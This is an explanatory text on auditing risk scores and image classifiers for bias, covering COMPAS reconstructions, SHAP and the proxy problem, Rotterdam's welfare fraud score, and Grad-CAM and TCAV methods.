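Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, checked the effect of age on COMPAS's raw scores, which are the numbers it calculates before converting them to ranks from 1 to 10. They looked at the lowest raw score at each age. If only the two age inputs, current age and age at first arrest, can lower a score, the lowest possible score for a 30-year-old belongs to someone first arrested at 30 who has no points on any other scale. Age alone determines that person's score, so the bottom edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows how much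 age contributes.

The edge was a smooth curve that flattened with age. On the violent-offense scale, each extra year of age lowers the score by 0.205 up to about age 22, by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48, and by 0.026 after that. Turning 21 therefore lowers the score about eight times as much as turning 51. On the general scale, each year lowers the score by 0.056 up to 33, by 0.033 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

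This reconstruction assumes that, for most ages, the file includes someone with the lowest possible value on every scale. The researchers could only partly check this, because the file lacks the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. But they found that at many ages several people with no criminal history had exactly the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if unrecorded answers were adding different amounts to their scores. The edge also kept its shape when the researchers used at most 150 people of each age, so the larger number of young people in the file didn't produce the bend.

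The reconstruction also casts doubt on the surrogate's low scores for 18- and 19-year-olds, because the age term in the recovered formula is highest at 18. Rudin and colleagues argue that the curves in *Distill-and-Compare* are unreliable because a surrogate can attribute the effects of unrecorded answers to age when those answers vary with age.

### Does race explain what is left?

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age term from everyone's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, using a linear formula and three more flexible methods. All four predicted it poorly. Adding race to the inputs lowered the typical error by only about 2 to 3 percent. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

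That conclusion is probably too strong. On the general scale, adding race to the linear formula lowered the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562, but when scores vary widely within each group, even a considerable gap between the groups adds little to the typical error. If half the defendants were Black and half were white, a gap of d between them would add d²/4 to the average squared error. The squared error fell by 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125, so d would be about 0.22 raw points. Being four years younger raises a young adult's score by the same amount. This calculation is rough because the file also includes other groups, but it shows that the small drop in error is consistent with a racial gap that could matter to a defendant.

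The researchers' claim in the abstract is more cautious and easier to defend. They say that age and criminal history could account for all of the score's apparent dependence on race. That possibility undermines ProPublica's regression, which found that Black defendants were more likely to be flagged than otherwise similar white defendants.

The regression's weakness is its broad age bands, which treat everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age. (A 2018 preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, wrongly said that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, and the published paper corrects this.) The median age at assessment in Broward was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in that band, but on the recovered curve they differ by about 0.34 points on the general scale, and the regression could have attributed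 some of that difference to race. The age gap within the band may be smaller than the gap between the medians, so 0.34 is only an illustration.

Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression with the same age bands and also found a large race effect, so ProPublica's arithmetic isn't in question. The dispute is over whether the effect comes from COMPAS or from the coarseness of the bands.

Age also accounts for part of the racial gap in error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, compared with 22 points for COMPAS in ProPublica's analysis.

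### The company's answer and the commentaries

The journal that published the paper invited replies, including one from Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza said that the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical specification, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the company transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide prints an equation, which a practitioner or reporter could easily take literally. They also read the company's answer as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had inferred. The answer doesn't fully confirm this, but the company apparently defended the guide's wording without claiming that the age term was linear.

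One of the company's two stronger technical objections concerned how Rudin and colleagues had checked that they had removed the whole effect of age from the score. They had compared models of the remainder with and without current age, but both versions included age at first arrest. This is closely related to current age, so the comparison was a weak test. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and couldn't find one.

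The other objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer lower edge for criminal history. Their original paper had described the score's dependence on criminal history as surprisingly weak, but at least part of that weakness may have come from counting charges instead of arrests.

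Some of the scores may also be wrong. The original paper lists people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but got a 1 for violent risk. Rudin and colleagues suspect data-entry errors, either in the COMPAS inputs or in their own records. They also questioned the data behind one of ProPublica's best-known comparisons, between a white man who scored 1 and a Black woman who scored 6. ProPublica listed three drunk-driving offenses and a battery for the man, but the court clerk's database showed only two drunk-driving cases, both from the same day.

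The other five commentaries were mostly about whether a readable formula is enough. Alexandra Chouldechova, whose theorem explains the conflict between ProPublica's measure and the company's, argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a secret one. She pointed out that *Gender Shades* had found bias with simple statistics, without access to a formula. Rudin and colleagues replied that a public formula often does make bias easier to find, and that it also helps people catch typing errors and lets judges weigh facts the score leaves out. Both points are right, but they concern different problems. Error rates can reveal a disparity without the formula, but the argument over age bands would have ended quickly if the COMPAS formula had been public.

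Brandon Garrett, a law professor, noted that Wisconsin's highest court treats the score as advice that a judge may discount, even though the judge knows no more than the defense about how COMPAS calculates it. Sarah Desmarais thought COMPAS got too much attention, given its obvious flaws and the many alternatives, and preferred convictions to arrests as an input. Greg Ridgeway objected that the paper neglected the questionnaire's other purpose, identifying what help a person needs. Shawn Bushway warned that decisions based entirely on criminal history give people no credit for later changes, such as joining a program for released prisoners.

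### Lay people and a two-input formula

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared the accuracy of COMPAS with that of people who had no training in criminal justice and very little information, rather than trying to recover the COMPAS formula. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, which gave sex, age, current charge, and the number of adult and juvenile offenses. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned immediately whether they were right.

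Individual participants were right about 62 percent of the time. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), pooling their answers raised this to 67 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67 percent. Using all seven of the study's inputs didn't help, since Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives 66.6 percent for that formula.

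The participants' errors are more relevant to a bias audit than their accuracy. These figures come from PBS's *criminal sentencing algorithm no more accurate than random people on the internet*:

| | Participants | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29.2% | 30.9% |
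| False negative rate, white defendants | 40.3% | 47.9% |

These participants didn't know the defendants' race, yet their errors differed between the two groups in much the same way as COMPAS's. Age, charges and criminal record were enough to produce a large disparity. The result supports Rudin and colleagues' view that a gap in error rates doesn't show that COMPAS uses race or a hidden proxy for it. But it doesn't rule out a hidden proxy, especially as the gaps were wider for COMPAS.

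equivant replied that the study had wrongly treated all 137 questionnaire items as inputs to the risk score. (Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 items behind the violent-offense score. That is probably compatible with the company's figure of six inputs, since a single input can be a scale built from many questions.) The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested the two-input formula on the same sample, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. That is a serious risk for a complicated model, but a formula with two inputs has little room to memorize thousands of people. A stronger version of the objection is that the formula might do worse outside Broward. equivant also argued that matching accuracy was good news for COMPAS, because it confirmed that the score predicts as well as a good risk tool should. This is reasonable as a defense of its accuracy,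 but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one that does equally well.

The result for lay people depended on the setting. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11 percent of defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, participants who got feedback 83 percent, and participants without feedback only 60 percent, because they greatly overestimated the risk. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89 percent of the time. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. The findings about lay people don't affect the two-input formula, which remains a good reason to doubt that Broward needed a secret score.

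Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of how COMPAS works. The participants' pooled predictions and COMPAS's were right about equally often, but they differed for 308 of the 1,000 defendants in the study.

### How unrecorded inputs can mislead an audit

A surrogate has a similar weakness, because very different formulas can produce similar scores. When inputs are correlated, a surrogate can use one that COMPAS ignores in place of one that COMPAS uses. Inputs missing from the data make this worse, and can make COMPAS seem racially biased when it isn't or hide bias that exists.

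For example, suppose a secret score adds 2 points for being out of work, and the auditor's file doesn't record employment. If 60 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants are out of work, Black defendants score 0.4 points higher on average. A surrogate model given race but not employment will attribute those 0.4 points to race. The auditor could correctly conclude that the score uses something related to race, but not that it uses race itself, and couldn't tell which input was responsible.

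Now suppose the score also adds 2 points for a drug problem, which the file doesn't record either. Suppose 30 percent of Black defendants and 50 percent of white defendants have one. The two differences cancel out, so both groups get an average of 1.8 points from the unrecorded answers, and the surrogate's race curve is flat. But the score still adds 2 points for being out of work, which is a proxy for race in this example, and a Black defendant who is out of work and has no drug problem still gets them.

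The same problem limits both reconstructions of COMPAS, since the Broward file has no answers about work, education or substance abuse. The race curve in *Distill-and-Compare* could come from those answers, and the small effect of race in the later study could be several larger effects that partly cancel. An auditor in this position should report a range instead of a single surrogate. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici did this in 2019 by considering all the models of a given type that imitate COMPAS about equally well and finding which depend most and least on race.

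A county could get a much better answer than any outside researcher. In their reply, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using the company's tools has full access to the risk variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, a sheriff's office could change one input at a time and see how the score changes.

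## Auditing a risk score when the model is available

An auditor who can run a risk score can enter any profile, real or altered, and see the resulting score, so they don't need to reconstruct the formula from old records.

The audit still starts by measuring a disparity among real people. The auditor then computes feature attributions for everyone in the file to find the inputs that contribute most to the gap. For each of those inputs, they plot a dependence curve, a graph of how the score moves as the input changes. Finally, they change one input at a time in real profiles, rerun the model and record the change in score. The attributions mainly help the auditor choose which of these experiments to run, because a model with hundreds of inputs allows far more experiments than anyone could interpret.

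### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the average score.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S keep this person's values and the remaining inputs take values from other people in the data. The attribution for input i is

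φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In words, the software adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the average output moves when i joins, and averages that movement over every possible order.

Suppose a lender's score starts at 0.1 and adds 0.2 for missed payments, 0.1 for renting, and another 0.2 for applicants with both. Half of all applicants have missed payments, half rent, and the two are independent. One applicant has both and scores 0.6.

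| What the software holds at this applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.45 |
| Renting | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 |

If missed payments come first, they add 0.15 and renting then adds 0.15. If renting comes first, it adds 0.10 and missed payments then add 0.20. Averaging the two orders gives 0.175 for missed payments and 0.125 for renting, which sum to 0.30, the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Twenty inputs have over a million possible sets, so software for models with many inputs either samples the sets or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

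Auditors often summarize an input's importance as the average size of its attributions, ignoring their signs. This can hide a large effect on a small group. For example, an input that adds 0.5 to the score of one person in a hundred has an importance of only about 0.01. For a bias audit, it is more useful to keep the signs, average each input's attributions within each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Each person's attributions sum to the difference between their score and the overall average score, so the differences between groups sum exactly to the gap between the groups' mean scores.

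LIME fits its simple formula, a weighted sum, to the model's scores for many altered copies of one person's profile, and the copies closest to the original influence the fit most. The auditor has to choose how quickly a copy's influence falls with its distance from the original, and a different choice can change the weights in the sum.

To draw a dependence curve for age, the auditor sets everyone's age to 20 and averages the scores, then does the same for 30, 40 and so on. Averaging can hide differences between groups. If having children raised women's scores by 0.1 and lowered men's by 0.1, a curve averaged over equal numbers of men and women would be flat, so it is worth drawing a separate curve for each group.

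### The proxy problem

Suppose a score starts at 0.1, adds 0.3 for living in one postcode, and does not use race as an input. Two racial groups are the same size, and 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in that postcode. Group A's mean score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 and group B's is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16, a gap of 0.18.

Race is not an input to the model, and SHAP divides the score only among the inputs, so race receives no attribution. Changing the race on someone's record doesn't change the score either. An auditor who ran only these two tests would find no sign of race in the score, even though it is more than twice as high, on average, for one racial group as for the other.

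Splitting the attributions by group shows that postcode accounts for the whole gap of 0.18. It contributes +0.15 for residents and −0.15 for everyone else, which averages +0.09 in group A and −0.09 in group B. The auditor needs to know people's race to do this, even though the model doesn't take race as an input.

SHAP values also depend on how the method fills in missing inputs. The more common setting uses values from anyone in the data, while some versions use values typical of people who share the characteristics already fixed. If the auditor lists race as an extra input that the model doesn't use, the common setting attributes zero to race. The other versions attribute 0.045 to race and 0.105 to postcode for a group A resident, because knowing someone's race changes the score one would expect for them. Auditors should report which version they used, since the results differ even though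 the model is the same.

Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017) describes an older tool that handles correlated inputs more aggressively. When it changes one input, it also removes from the others whatever a linear formula could predict from that input. Removing the part of postcode that race predicts would close the gap between the two groups' mean scores. In a test on a stand-in for COMPAS, built from ProPublica's file, race ranked second in importance (0.23), behind prior offenses (0.36). This is weak evidence about COMPAS itself, partly because the stand-in's inputs included whether the person later reoffended, which COMPAS couldn't have used.

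A model's predictions can differ widely between racial groups even when race is an input and has a small attribution. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present an add-on for code editors that trains a small neural network on a dataset and audits the network. They tested it on Adult, a set of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. Yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favorable predictions was 0.564, far below the 0.8 that US employment law uses as a rule of thumb for adverse impact.

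Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions through correlated inputs. That is plausible, but recorded incomes in Adult also differ by race, so even an accurate network would show a gap. The tool sorts people into two groups for each attribute, which is crude for a race variable with five categories. Because it audits its own network, the figures don't describe any score in use.

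The paper's changed-profile result needs more caution. When Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari varied age, race, sex and native country, they counted 96 percent of people as discriminated against. But their measure, as printed, is the entropy (uncertainty) of a person's average prediction, which is high whenever the network is unsure. Someone whose predicted chance of a high income stayed at 30 percent whatever their race or sex would get 0.88 bits, well over the cutoff of 0.1. The ratio between each person's lowest and highest predicted chance is better evidence that predictions depend on the four attributes. It averaged 0.581, though it doesn't separate the effect of race from that of the other three.

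### When changed profiles mislead

Changing one input can also create an applicant unlike anyone in the data. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example from a German file of credit applicants in which no single woman wanted a car loan. A lender that approves all single people who want a car loan and a lender that approves only single men who want one would approve the same people in this file. But changing "male" to "female" on an approved application would reverse only the second lender's decision.

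Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of rules exists whenever the data contain a proxy, which they define as a variable that lets someone deduce the protected attribute in some context. They would call both lenders biased. They test a decision by finding the smallest set of facts about the person that guarantees it. If that set omits gender but fits only men among real applicants, they count the decision as proxy discrimination.

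The definition can catch combinations of innocent-looking inputs, but only if they reveal race or sex with certainty. The postcode in the earlier example would not qualify, because a fifth of group B also lives there, so a resident's race cannot be deduced from it. Most proxies in real data fail the definition for the same reason. The German example does qualify, but its deduction holds only within the dataset, since single women elsewhere do borrow money for cars.

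### Rotterdam's welfare score

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a risk score to decide which welfare recipients to re-examine. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and published its findings with WIRED in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the journalists made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. It later also handed over the model file. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the code of a web page of charts.

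*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees. Each tree has up to nine yes-or-no questions and corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The 315 inputs included age, sex, neighborhood, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language, the closest proxy for ethnicity that the journalists could identify. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year.

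The journalists first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women in the training data. They then made two copies of the data, set everyone to "male" in one and "female" in the other, and ran the model on both. They did the equivalent for all 315 inputs. They counted a person as flagged if their score was above the cutoff for the top tenth of the original data. Some inputs had to change together. For example, anyone listed as having two children must also be listed as a parent. The team found more than 130 rules of this kind. They also repeated the tests on artificial profiles with similar statistics, and mostly got similar results.

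| Characteristic | Real groups compared | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Mean score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Flagged almost 1.7 times as often as recipients overall | 1.09 times as often, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost twice as often as those who had passed | More than 1.5 times as often |

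Both columns are necessary because comparing groups in the data can misstate how much the model depends on a characteristic. Comparing men and women understates the model's dependence on sex, because other characteristics partly offset the penalty for being a woman. For parents, the comparison overstates the model's dependence on parenthood, because most of the disparity comes from characteristics that tend to accompany it, such as having been in a relationship.

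Age had the largest effect of any single input. Changing it alone moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Changing all the inputs on Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made people 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. Changing inputs in combination had an even larger effect. Giving everyone the profile of a migrant mother put more than 26 percent of them over the cutoff, over five times as many as the profile of a single Dutch man. Some of those altered people would be very unusual, so the exact multiple is less reliable than the direction of the difference.

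These results establish disparity and dependence. They don't show whether the model overestimated anyone's risk, because the data didn't include the outcomes of past investigations. Without those outcomes, the journalists couldn't calculate false positive rates or check whether women and men with the same score broke the rules equally often.

The score wasn't very accurate for anyone. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found irregularities in about 21 percent of recipients. If "better" refers to the share of investigations that found irregularities, about two-thirds of the people the score flagged had nothing wrong with their benefits.

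### The city's response and later official findings

Rotterdam accepted the findings and told the journalists that its own testing had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the score in 2021, and it agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The code also contained a ready-to-use script for checking whether groups were over-represented among those flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, about Amsterdam's redesigned score, notes that Rotterdam had never run this check. The city may have relied on other tests.

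By 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had publicly warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy was a proxy that could bias the results, and that there were too few safeguards against this. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have spotted the bias by examining the input categories before it used the model.

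Rotterdam then began work on a replacement. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) describes a readable model, trained only on people the city selected at random for re-examination, so that earlier ways of choosing suspects would not carry over. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), written after the data protection regulator asked for information, reports that the city had paused that project too by September 2023. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the national government left it to the regulator and the courts to judge whether the score was lawful.

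### Removing proxies or justifying them

Removing every proxy, as some people propose, is difficult. Rotterdam revised its inputs repeatedly and still couldn't eliminate the bias. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which Braun and colleagues cite, considers selecting people as high risk by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. But even without the language inputs, a model could have learned something similar from caseworkers' estimates of how soon a person would find work, because people who hadn't passed the language requirement tended to get worse estimates.

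Others think a gap stops being a problem once ordinary inputs explain it. In the postcode example, postcode explains the whole gap, but attributions don't contain the facts needed to judge whether that is reassuring. Two hypothetical towns, Ashby and Milton, have the same population as that example. In Ashby, 40 percent of people in the postcode default on loans and 10 percent of people elsewhere do, whatever their race. In Milton, 34 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B default, wherever they live.

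The groups' default rates are the same in both towns. In Ashby the postcode is a real predictor, and adding 0.3 for it is accurate. In Milton it predicts nothing once race is known, but 30.4 percent of the postcode's residents default, compared with 19.6 percent of other people, because more of them belong to group A. A model trained without race would add about 0.11 for the Milton postcode, only as a substitute for race. SHAP would give postcode a positive attribution for residents of either town. To tell the towns apart, the auditor has to compare default rates inside and outside the postcode within each racial group, which requires both race labels and outcomes. Lighthouse lacked the outcomes for Rotterdam, and recorded fraud would in any case partly reflect where investigators had looked.

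An input may predict the outcome and still be inappropriate to use. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) gave non-binding advice on the inputs to Rotterdam's welfare risk score. Their committee included ombudsman staff, academics and a city politician. They accepted age, missed appointments and type of household, but rejected postcode, sex, number of children, visits to a psychologist and "assertiveness". They also rejected low literacy, even though people who struggle to read are more likely to make mistakes on a benefit form.

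Their reason was the purpose of the score. If re-examination were a service that helped people correct their forms, literacy could be a sensible way to find those who needed it. The city says this is roughly what happens, and that a re-examination is a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation. The committee accepted that this was formally true but noted that recipients can experience the invitation as an accusation, and judged the inputs on that basis. That seems right for Rotterdam, where Lighthouse found that some referrals led to home visits and that small errors had cost people benefits.

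Sonna and Grastien propose comparing people of equal aptitude, the quality a decision should be based on, such as the ability to repay a loan. The same aptitude may appear differently in men's and women's records, so their method translates one group's records into the other's before comparing decisions. This addresses the right question, but someone has to supply the translation because an ordinary dataset doesn't include it.

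Computable, an IT news site, reported that the Dutch data protection authority ruled a risk score used by the education agency DUO discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no objective justification for the proxies it used. DUO used the score to check for misuse of grants for students living away from home, basing it on type of education, age and the distance between addresses. Students with a non-European migration background scored higher and faced more checks.

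## Heat maps and concept scores for image classifiers

The journalists who audited Rotterdam's welfare score could change "female" to "male" in a file and rerun the model. A photograph has no such entry, because an image classifier receives it as a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel stands for gender or skin tone. In the late 2010s researchers addressed this with new kinds of heat map and with concept scores, which estimate whether an idea the auditor chooses, such as "woman", raises a label's score. Both methods described here need access to the model's internal numbers. The best-known experiments used networks that are now old, but auditors still use both methods in some form.

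### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a kind of heat map that is still among the most common. It works on convolutional neural networks, in which each layer slides many small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears. In the last of these layers, the patterns can be as complex as hair or a collar. Each grid there had 14 × 14 cells in two networks the researchers used.

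Suppose an auditor wants to know why a network labeled someone a nurse. Grad-CAM starts from the network's score for "nurse", y, and calculates the gradient, which is how fast y would rise if the number in each cell of each feature map rose slightly. It averages the gradient over all Z cells of a feature map to get one weight for that map. Then it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, sets negative values to zero and stretches the grid over the photograph:

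αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. For example, a network might have one feature map for long hair, with a weight of 0.5 for "nurse", and one for stethoscopes, with a weight of −0.2. If the hair map has a value of 4 at the person's head, the heat there is 2. If the stethoscope map has a value of 3 at the chest, the result is −0.6, which is set to zero, so the heat map highlights only the hair.

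Grad-CAM averages gradients across locations, which can put heat in the wrong place. Suppose a detector for white cloth has a reading of 2 at both a coat and a curtain, but only the coat affects the score. The gradient is 1 at the coat and 0 at the curtain. Grad-CAM multiplies both readings by the average gradient, 0.5, so both get a heat of 1. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that a variant without the averaging, unlike Grad-CAM, always reflects the locations the network used, provided that the network ends in a single fully connected layer.

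### Doctors, nurses and snowboarders

Selvaraju and colleagues tried their method on a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training images were the top 250 results for each word from a popular image search engine. In these results, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The network did well on other search results but was only 82 percent accurate on the test images, where it labeled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The heat maps highlighted people's faces and hair.

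The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90 percent on what the paper calls a more balanced test set. In the paper's examples, the heat maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

This is a good example of how a heat map can suggest a repair, but most of the evidence for bias comes from the errors and the retraining. The paper doesn't report how often the maps highlighted faces, or accuracy by gender. An auditor with gender labels could have found the disparity without the maps. The two accuracy figures may also come from different test images.

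Heat maps are more informative when the person and the misleading clue are in different parts of the picture. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied a model that writes captions for photographs. The model's training photographs showed about three men for every woman, and its captions gave the wrong gender for 34 percent of women and 4 percent of men.

To test whether the model relied on the surroundings, the researchers made heat maps for the word "man" or "woman" and checked whether the brightest point lay on the person. They used Grad-CAM and also made occlusion maps by blacking out one square of the photograph at a time and recording how far the word's probability fell. On photographs with equal numbers of men and women, the brightest point of the occlusion map lay on the person 43 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a random point. When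 it was not on the person, it was on umbrellas, benches and suitcases more often for women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas more often for men.

The researchers then trained a new version to give "man" and "woman" equal probability when the person was blanked out, and to be confident when the person was visible. The share of women given the wrong gender fell to 13 percent, while the share of men stayed below 5 percent. Part of the improvement came from the new model more often using a neutral word such as "person". Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data alone had left the error rate for women at 34 percent. For men, the brightest point of the new model's occlusion map lay on the person 51 percent of the time, up from 40 percent.

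The occlusion maps are the stronger evidence here because blacking out a square and rerunning the model directly tests whether the output depends on that square. However, a photograph with a black square is unlike anything in the training data.

### What a location leaves out

A highlighted umbrella is informative because it isn't part of the person, but a highlighted face is much harder to interpret. Skin tone, make-up, expression and signs of age are all in the same area, and the heat map can look the same whichever of them raised the score. Tong and Kagal (2020) point out in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* that some causes of bias, such as lighting and image quality, affect the whole picture, so people looking for an object in a heat map will miss them.

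Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, ran into this problem with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels. They scored the overlap between the Grad-CAM maps for two labels from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The map for "wearing lipstick" should center on the mouth, but it spread to the eyes, nose and hair. Its overlap with the map for "male" was 0.94. This suggests the network was using other signs of gender to guess who wore lipstick.

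The map for "eyeglasses" also had a high overlap score with "male", 0.86, even though the network's predictions for the two labels were only weakly correlated. To check this overlap, the researchers trained separate gender classifiers on people with and without glasses. For people with glasses, the gender map moved from the eyes to the mouth. The original classifier had probably been using features around the eyes that glasses hide, so the overlap was misleading.

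The researchers varied how strongly the wavy-hair and blond-hair labels were correlated with gender in the training images, then retrained the classifier. As the correlation weakened, the heat map for wavy hair overlapped less with the "male" map, but the overlap for blond hair didn't change. Something that the labels don't record may therefore connect blond hair with gender in these portraits.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

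A heat map can look convincing even if it reveals almost nothing about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

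Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which makes finely detailed maps by discarding negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced maps that did not change however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version that Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed alongside the basic one, failed in the same way. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. An auditor looking at such a map for an image of a nurse could see clearly drawn eyes and hair whether or not the classifier had used them.

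Two other methods produced maps in which a bird was still recognizable after several layers had been randomized. But the signs, which distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, no longer matched those in the original maps, and someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

Later papers disputed how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the results, and on modified tasks both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticized randomizing weights from the output layer down. The lower layers stay intact at first and still detect the same image patterns, so even a good map may change only partly.

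Passing the checks isn't strong evidence that a method works, since a method that printed random speckles would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the weight test only as a complement to other measures. Auditors can still use the checks as an easy way to reject bad methods.

### Concept scores

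In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that starts from a named concept instead of a location in the image.

To test whether "woman" affects the label "apron", an auditor collects photographs of women and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the numbers in one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept activation vector, v, which is an attribute direction in the classifier's own latent space. Finally, the auditor takes photographs of aprons and calculates, for each one, whether a tiny step along v would raise the score for "apron":

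S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of class photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class photographs)

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that photograph x produces in the layer, h is the rest of the network, which turns that list into the class score, and ∇h is the gradient of h. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four photographs of aprons:

| Photograph | Gradient of the "apron" score | S(x) | Does a step towards "woman" raise the score? |
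|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.20 | No |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | Yes |

The TCAV score is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The first photograph counts the same as the second, although its S(x) is seven times as large. A high TCAV score therefore means that the concept consistently raises the classifier's output for the class, though possibly by very little.

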